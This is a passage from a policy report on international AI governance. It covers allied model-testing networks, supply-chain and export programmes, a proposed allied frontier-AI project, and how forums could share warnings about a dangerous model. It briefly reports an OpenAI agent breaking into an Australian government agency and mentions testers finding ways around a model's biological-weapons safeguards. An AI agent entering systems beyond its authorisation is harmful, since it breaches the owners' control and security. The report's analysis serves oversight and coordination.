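Britain led the second strand, on hacking. Institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models the same public sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings one at a time. Doubling the text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse when its answers were more random, while the other hardly changed. The models ran into faults in the test software on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may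 have understated their skill, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overstating it.

The institutes have since begun to write down what they learned, and they completed their first guidance in July 2026. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on an American draft and covers tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves out the tests that matter most for weapons and loss of control: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. The members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

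### Supply chains and exports

The US government runs the commercial side of SCSP's plan through separate programmes. In late June 2026 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the US supply-chain initiative, while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). The American AI Exports Program supports groups of companies that sell complete packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. It had received 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

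Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the access ban also undercut the export drive, at a time when other countries already wanted their own AI.

| Arrangement | Members | Output by late 2026 | US involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 and the EU, with a wider Friends Group | Voluntary code; published reports from at least 25 organisations | Member; several leading US companies pledged to report |
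| Évian summit | The G7 and the EU; three partner countries backed the statement | Requests to finance ministries and cyber experts | Took part; controlled access to the models under discussion |
| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU | Three joint tests; guidance on automated testing | Founding member; absent from the third test |
| Pax Silica | The US and partners, including the EU | Cooperation on chips, minerals and AI supply chains | Leads it |
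| American AI Exports Program | Groups of companies | 78 applications for export packages | Runs it |

### An allied project to build frontier AI

A more radical idea is for the allies to build the most powerful models together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted online in 2025) proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States. Its partners would include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

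People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a better comparison, because frontier AI has military uses and China would not be a member. Allies helped to pay for the F-35 in tiers, and their tier determined how much technology they received and when. The AI partnership would grow in five steps:

1. Governments agree on funding and commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips.
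2. The partnership builds a computing cluster, probably in the United States under American security, and trains one frontier model, with safety tests before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and model.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. Companies can then join it or build smaller models.
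5. The partnership becomes a place to monitor agreements with rivals, who remain outside.

People in member countries would use the models online, or licensed organisations would hold copies and offer access locally. The US government would make the main decisions. Allies and companies could object and, as a last resort, leave.

Belfield compares this allied project with leaving frontier AI to private companies or to a purely national project. In his judgement, the allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He reasons that a single project with a clear lead would have time to test its models properly, and that a dozen partners would make secret or reckless decisions harder.

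The proposal assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress. In 2024 Belfield put the cost of training a frontier model at $10–100 million and expected it to reach $10–100 billion within a decade, with the clusters costing about ten times as much. By 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 and draw 5 gigawatts, the output of one of the largest nuclear power stations. Only governments and a few giant companies could pay for that. If developers find cheaper methods, or learn to train large models across many small sites, the partnership could no longer control the frontier by controlling chips, which Belfield accepts would weaken his case.

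Belfield also assumes the allies have bargaining power. They make essential chips and chipmaking machines, and some have cheap electricity. In principle, they could threaten to build a project without the United States. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection, so he calls this a second-best option and doubts its credibility.

That weakness looks serious after June 2026, when Washington withdrew two commercial models from its allies with hardly any warning. Belfield's partnership would put the main cluster in the United States, and the allies might have given up their own frontier projects to join. A government that had just lost access to Mythos would want a much stronger guarantee than a right to be consulted.

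The other difficulty is how China would react. Belfield argues that Beijing would fear a surprise attack less from an allied project, because an American president could not easily persuade so many partners to keep it secret. The partnership could also show China edited versions of its safety assessments. Belfield may be right about surprise attacks, but the project is supposed to secure a clear lead by reserving the best chips for its members, and Chinese leaders would probably care more about that lead than about the partnership's procedures.

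### What trusted partners can share

A smaller forum that only tested models would be much easier to set up, and trust would be its main advantage. If British testers discovered a way around a model's safeguards against biological weapons, they could tell Washington and Tokyo the same day. They would be very unlikely to tell Beijing, and they could not publish it. Canada's institute argues for openness about test methods but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and ways of breaking safeguards, according to UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting. A closed group could exchange some of this material, as the United States shares intelligence with Britain, Canada and Australia. The network's published exercises are no evidence that it does so, because they used public tasks and disguised the names of the models.

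Before the Évian summit, Chan, Alden and Bjola proposed that G7 members also accept each other's safety assessments of high-risk AI agents before release and tell one another about incidents involving agents in critical sectors. Accepting foreign assessments would save developers from repeating the same test in several countries. But the joint exercise showed how much results can depend on the judge and the test software, so a pass in one country may mean little in another until the institutes agree on methods.

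Sharing incident reports requires less agreement, because governments can warn each other without having a common pass mark. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 about the OpenAI agent's June break-in at a government agency. Unless Australia had already told its allies privately, a shared reporting system would have let them check their own networks three months earlier.

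Small groups of allies do not always agree quickly. The G7 wrote its code of conduct in about five months in 2023, but the testing network took 20 months to complete guidance on the simplest kind of test.

### China outside, and allies who disagree

A forum without China can still study Chinese open-weight models, but it cannot inspect a closed Chinese model, delay a release in Beijing or learn of an escape from a Chinese laboratory. Bitter observes that a G7 framework that excludes China has a weak claim to represent the world.

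Beijing can also describe such a group as containment. At the United Nations in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised countries for forming a "petty us-versus-them clique in the tech sector". American officials strengthen his argument when they present a testing network as a way to counter authoritarian influence. SCSP's plan also had this problem, since the same forum would have both judged whether AI was safe and helped its members win customers from China.

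Some American experts want to keep the two purposes together. *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), by a commission of the Atlantic Council think tank, calls for an "allied AI stack" with shared institutions and compatible standards. It argues that American strength grows with the number of capable allies, and warns that alliances could fracture without a strategy for AI. Shared standards would help allies use each other's tests and products. But the commission included executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, which would profit from selling the stack. Chinese officials are unlikely to trust a safety standard that also serves as a sales requirement. Chinese scientists would have more reason to use the testing institutes' results if the institutes were kept apart from the export programmes and published their methods.

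The allies' disagreements with Washington may be harder to overcome. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the Trump administration rejects European AI rules. Macron called for stronger international regulation at Évian, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how Washington, under its June order, also uses a classified threshold to choose which models it previews. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Allies that have not seen the threshold cannot match their tests to it.

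These governments could still share a test without agreeing on how to act on the results. If several institutes found that a model gave dangerous help with a pathogen, the EU could use the finding to enforce its law, and the US could ask the developer to fix the model voluntarily. SCSP's group to judge violations would have to wait. The institutes would need dependable access to American models, even during disputes over trade or regulation. Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows that the US government can exempt named partners from its controls. The government could give the network's institutes a standing exemption for safety testing.

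## How should the forums fit together?

Governments have divided the gravest AI risks among several bodies instead of assigning them to one central body, mostly without planning to. The US-China dialogue, the allied testing network and the UN panel all deal with some of the same dangers, but no agreement settles which of them does what, or what information they should share with one another.

### One body or several?

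*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from the history of trade, environmental and other institutions. It finds that a central body has more influence. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, industry replaced harmful chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that became a problem for climate negotiators. Governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol. A single body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters to small states and charities that cannot send experts to every meeting.

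But central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 countries needed 91 months to cut them by 38%, although that round covered many more subjects. Strict rules deter countries from joining, so a central body usually has to choose between wide membership and strong commitments. A central body that works badly can also block a better one, which Cihon and his co-authors call "a fate worse than fragmentation". They concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether to centralise in principle, and that researchers should meanwhile watch whether the existing bodies fill gaps or conflict.

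Scholars call the alternative a "regime complex", which Cihon and colleagues define as a network of three or more international arrangements on one subject, with overlapping members and rules that may interfere with each other. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes AI governance as a regime complex. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later survey of more than a hundred institutions found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour.

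Some experts think this looseness is an advantage. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare it to the internet, where traffic takes another route if one link fails. The comparison is only partly right. Internet traffic can change route because every network uses the same protocols, but AI forums have no common format for test results or incident reports, so a warning stuck in one forum will not automatically reach another.

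Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* suggests building such connections deliberately. One document serves as an "anchor" that others "hook" onto, so countries can keep different rules and still use each other's work. For example, a company's report under the G7's Hiroshima process could also help it meet the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

Better connections between the forums will not help countries that belong to none of them. In 2024 the United Nations counted seven leading AI initiatives. Only the G7 countries had joined all of them, and a hundred states had joined none. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, who cites these figures in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, also doubts that institutional design is the main obstacle. The states and companies with the power to act may have little reason to, and major institutions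 have usually been created after disasters, as the United Nations was after the Second World War.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) goes further and denies that strategic AI belongs to a regime complex. It argues that commercial AI has overlapping standards bodies and regulators, but military AI develops inside rival blocs that no rearrangement of institutions will bring together. This is largely true of weapons programmes, but the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the new incident channel show that the blocs can agree on narrow points.

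### Forum shopping and China's own organization

Cihon and colleagues describe several forms of forum shopping: a state can move an issue to another body, leave a body, create a new one, or play several off against each other. Powerful states are best at this. For example, when developing countries raised intellectual property in a UN trade body, rich countries moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, where they got stricter rules. But forum shopping can also break a deadlock. Campaigners and sympathetic governments moved the issue of landmines out of stalled UN talks and won a treaty banning them in 1997, though the United States, China and Russia did not join.

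SCSP wanted China in FAIRR, its proposed forum for regulators, partly so that Beijing would not gather other countries around rules hostile to American interests. It gave a similar reason for admitting non-G20 states with capable AI companies.

SCSP was right about what China would do. Beijing published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a month after SCSP's report, and the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed in July 2026. Since FAIRR was never set up, we cannot know whether a seat there would have stopped China. But China already had seats in the G20, APEC and the United Nations while it was planning WAICO, and it had attended the AI summits. It also belonged to the World Bank when it proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013. At the time, the US Congress was holding up a reform that would have given China more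 votes in the International Monetary Fund. Membership without much influence did not satisfy Beijing then, and FAIRR would probably have given China far fewer votes than the United States.

WAICO also appeals to countries that FAIRR would have left out. Guey and colleagues scored 15 AI bodies and agreements by adding up their emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting their emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN dialogue and panel 0, the Hiroshima process −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined a focus on development and sovereignty with membership open to any state. Most of the team work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored WAICO on its stated plans before it had done anything. Even so, the scores help to explain its appeal. Most poorer countries are not in the G20 and have no frontier developers,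 so they would have had no seat in FAIRR. China could have courted them whether or not it had a seat itself.

Washington also favours the forums that suit it. It opposed the UN panel, used its G20 presidency to discourage new regulators and recruited partners for Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that Kazakhstan is the only country to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The two do not formally conflict, because Pax Silica deals with chips and minerals and WAICO deals with standards and training. But in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several experts worried that together they would make AI governance look like a choice between two camps.

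Rival forums can still adopt the same rules. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two groups on cyber security, one backed by the United States and the other by Russia. The Indian Express article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that in 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 voluntary norms. Governments had agreed on those norms in 2015, before the split, so each group started from the same text. The AI forums have no such shared text yet. If governments soon agreed on a definition of a serious AI incident, WAICO and the G7 could each adopt it instead of writing competing ones.

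### Who should agree first?

Allies could agree among themselves and then approach China. The G7 countries did this in 1987, when they agreed to restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China promised in 1992 to observe the limits, after the United States sanctioned Chinese companies, and it published its own list of controlled items in 2002. Washington repeatedly accused Chinese firms of breaking China's promises. China applied to join the agreement in 2004, but the members have never admitted it.

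The missile group had a threshold that anyone could measure, and only a few countries could make the goods it covered. Neither is true of AI models, which are easy to copy once a developer releases the weights. The United States also had more to offer China then, since it could lift sanctions and license American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. Today it is tightening chip controls for its own reasons and has kept them out of the AI talks.

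Beijing would probably be suspicious of a text that the allies had already finished. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls. SCSP hoped that allied rules might become the "seed" of worldwide ones. Test methods are more likely than limits to spread this way, because Chinese scientists can use a published method without their government having to accept anything.

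Washington and Beijing could instead agree first and let others join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began this way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Other governments then secured a disarmament pledge and stronger language on peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty opened for signature the following July. France and China did not join until 1992, and India has never joined.

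The treaty shows that two rivals can start a negotiation that nobody else could, and that other states can still improve the text. Kerry and colleagues think that limits on military AI have to begin with the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them. But in 1967 both superpowers wanted to bind everyone else, whereas Trump now opposes worldwide rules and China wants the United Nations to write them. So neither is preparing a draft for others to sign.

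Bilateral talks can also be slow. Sullivan recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, and China had to consider that an agreement with the United States would expose a difference with Russia.

Both kinds of work could also go on at once, with fixed links between them. The best precedent is nuclear testing. From 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a test ban among themselves. Meanwhile, under the disarmament conference in Geneva, scientists from a wider group of countries studied how to detect explosions with seismic instruments. The three-power talks ended without a treaty in 1980, but the scientists went on to run large trials in which countries exchanged seismic data. Their work became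 a basis for the monitoring network of the 1996 test-ban treaty.

AI testers could make similar progress while their governments quarrel, since laboratories in both countries can work on the same open models. The precedent is weaker for verification, because a seismic station can detect an explosion in another country, but nobody can detect from abroad what a laboratory has trained a model to do.

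The forums would need more specific links than a general promise to stay in touch. They could all use the same form for incident reports. After each US-China session, the two governments could send the UN panel a list of the topics covered and any terms defined. The three nuclear powers did something like this in July 1980, when they gave the Geneva conference a joint report on their talks. The report came after three years of negotiation and only months before the talks ended, too late for other countries to have much influence.

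Running the forums in parallel fits the present situation best, because all of them have already started and none has to wait for the others. But it also gives governments an easy excuse to avoid a subject. The United States can refuse to discuss it at the United Nations because it is already talking to China, and China can refuse to discuss it with the United States because it is already talking at the United Nations.

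### One dangerous model in three forums

To see what the forums would have to pass to one another, suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model. A week later, British government testers find that it can guide untrained people through a difficult stage of making a dangerous pathogen.

The testers would first ask one or two allied institutes to repeat the work. Automated judges make many mistakes, so a second team with its own reviewers could prevent a false alarm. The allies could also measure how much the model adds to what people can get from textbooks or older models. But they could not make the Chinese developer do anything, and by then thousands of people might have downloaded the model.

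Beijing could act against the developer faster than anyone else, by having the company take down its official copy and fix the next version. But the warning would not fit easily into the incident channel. As Bessent described the channel, each government would report on its own models, and this would be an American message about a Chinese model that has not yet harmed anyone. The regular dialogue might not meet for months. The two governments would need to agree in advance that either may use the incident channel to report a danger in the other's models.

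Chinese officials might suspect that Washington was trying to damage a cheap competitor, but they would be more likely to believe a result they could check. If the Americans named the stage of the work and said how often the model had succeeded, the Shanghai AI Laboratory could write its own questions about that stage and run its own test. Keeping trade out of the exchange would also help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls were not part of the discussion when Bessent made his proposal in New York.

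The allied group and the bilateral channel could interfere with each other here. Intelligence partners normally need the supplier's permission before passing on a secret. Britain would therefore have to consent before Washington told Beijing, and Washington might delay the message during a difficult week of tariff talks. A deadline would help. If Washington had not sent the warning within, say, 48 hours, Britain could send it directly.

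Other countries would also need to know, because the model could be on computers anywhere. Governments could ask companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully, and hospitals to watch for unusual infections. A worldwide forum could spread that advice and arrange help for countries with few laboratories, but it could not order anyone to withdraw a model.

The more governments receive a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* governments. That is about 2% for two governments, 10% for the ten members of the testing network and 86% for all 193 UN members. The 1% is invented, and some governments are much more careful than others, but governments should share less specific details in larger groups.

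| Forum | What it could receive | What to withhold from it |
|---|---|---|
| A few allied testing institutes | Test questions, full answers and scores, kept in secure facilities | Company secrets unrelated to the danger |
| US-China channel | Model version, stage of the work, number of attempts, success rate | Test questions, the model's answers, ways around its safeguards |
| Worldwide forum | The type of danger, protective measures and, later, the model's name | The stage of the work and anything else that would help someone repeat the result |

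The hardest decision is when to name the model. Once it is named, governments can ask websites to remove it, but would-be attackers also learn which model to save. The allies could first tell the main hosting sites in confidence and announce the name after those sites had removed the model, though some copies would survive.

Poorer countries might also object to the removal itself. The Biological Weapons Convention promises its members the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries have cited that promise in objecting to the Australia Group, a group of states that has coordinated export controls on chemical and biological goods since 1985. They could make the same complaint if their scientists used a free model for vaccine research and a group of rich countries tried to remove it. In a worldwide forum they could at least argue for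 a less restrictive measure, such as better screening of DNA orders.

The technical problem would be easier with a closed American model, because the developer could block the dangerous answers for every user at once. But Washington could fix the fault quietly, and China and the allies might never learn about it or know that some of their residents had already used the model.

### What other countries fear

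Two days before Xi arrived in Washington in September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked for something broader than a bilateral channel. Presidents and prime ministers from 20 countries signed it, and the EU joined them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they want companies to be required to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, support verification and call states together when a model crosses an agreed threshold.

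Neither the United States nor China signed the call. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing at the launch, so it does not represent all the countries that the two powers have left out. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) suggests that India wanted to avoid committing itself. India has joined Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO.

The Tribune warns that Washington and Beijing could define an "incident" or a "capability threshold" between themselves and present the definitions to everyone else as settled. It urges India to help shape them now.

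Another worry is that other countries depend on American and Chinese models. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* warned before the February AI summit in India that the two powers could use this dependence to coerce those countries. It proposed that middle powers such as the EU, Britain, Canada, India and Japan pool their money and research. Four months later, Washington cut its allies off from two Anthropic models. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman called the November meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling", because smaller nations are already dangerously dependent.

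A US-China plot to run AI together seems unlikely while the two governments can agree on so little. The Tribune itself points out that they compete for customers, which gives countries like India some leverage. A more immediate problem is that the incident channel connects only the United States and China. The September agreement would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI model had entered one of its services in June.

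Regular briefings would be the easiest remedy. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, American negotiators consulted NATO allies through a special group. When the United States and the Soviet Union considered a deal that would have left 100 Soviet warheads in Asia, Japan and China objected. The 1987 treaty banned the missiles everywhere, partly because a complete ban was also easier to verify. Allies can only have such influence if they hear about a deal before the two sides finish it. In Axios, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for partners to be part of the process so that they could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

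A short note approved by both Washington and Beijing would be more useful than separate briefings, even if it listed only the topics and the points still in dispute. Washington would naturally brief its allies, and Beijing could brief the members of WAICO. But the two governments published different accounts of their September agreement, and briefing separately could spread the confusion.

Observer seats would give other countries more information but would be harder to arrange. The two governments would quarrel over whom to invite, and officials speak less freely when others are watching. Technical sessions are more promising. From 2007 Britain worked with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, on ways to check that a state had dismantled a warhead without revealing its design. Similarly, a third country could watch American and Chinese experts test one open model and compare their results.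 Singapore would be a plausible choice because it has its own testing institute and its prime minister signed the September call. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that he signed because he thinks safeguards need international cooperation.

The United Nations already has a shared scientific panel. It gives smaller states an account of the risks that isn't under US or Chinese control, and its experts could propose definitions before Washington and Beijing settle on their own. Tanner and colleagues report that experts already saw views on AI risks converging, including on biosecurity, partly because the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* cover similar issues. However, the panel cannot tell a government what happened in a closed meeting.

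None of these remedies would have warned Australia in June. Such a warning would require the United States and China to promise to notify any country whose computers their companies' AI agents had entered. The office that writes to Beijing could send the same form to Canberra. This arrangement would not require a new institution or an agreement on which countries get a seat.
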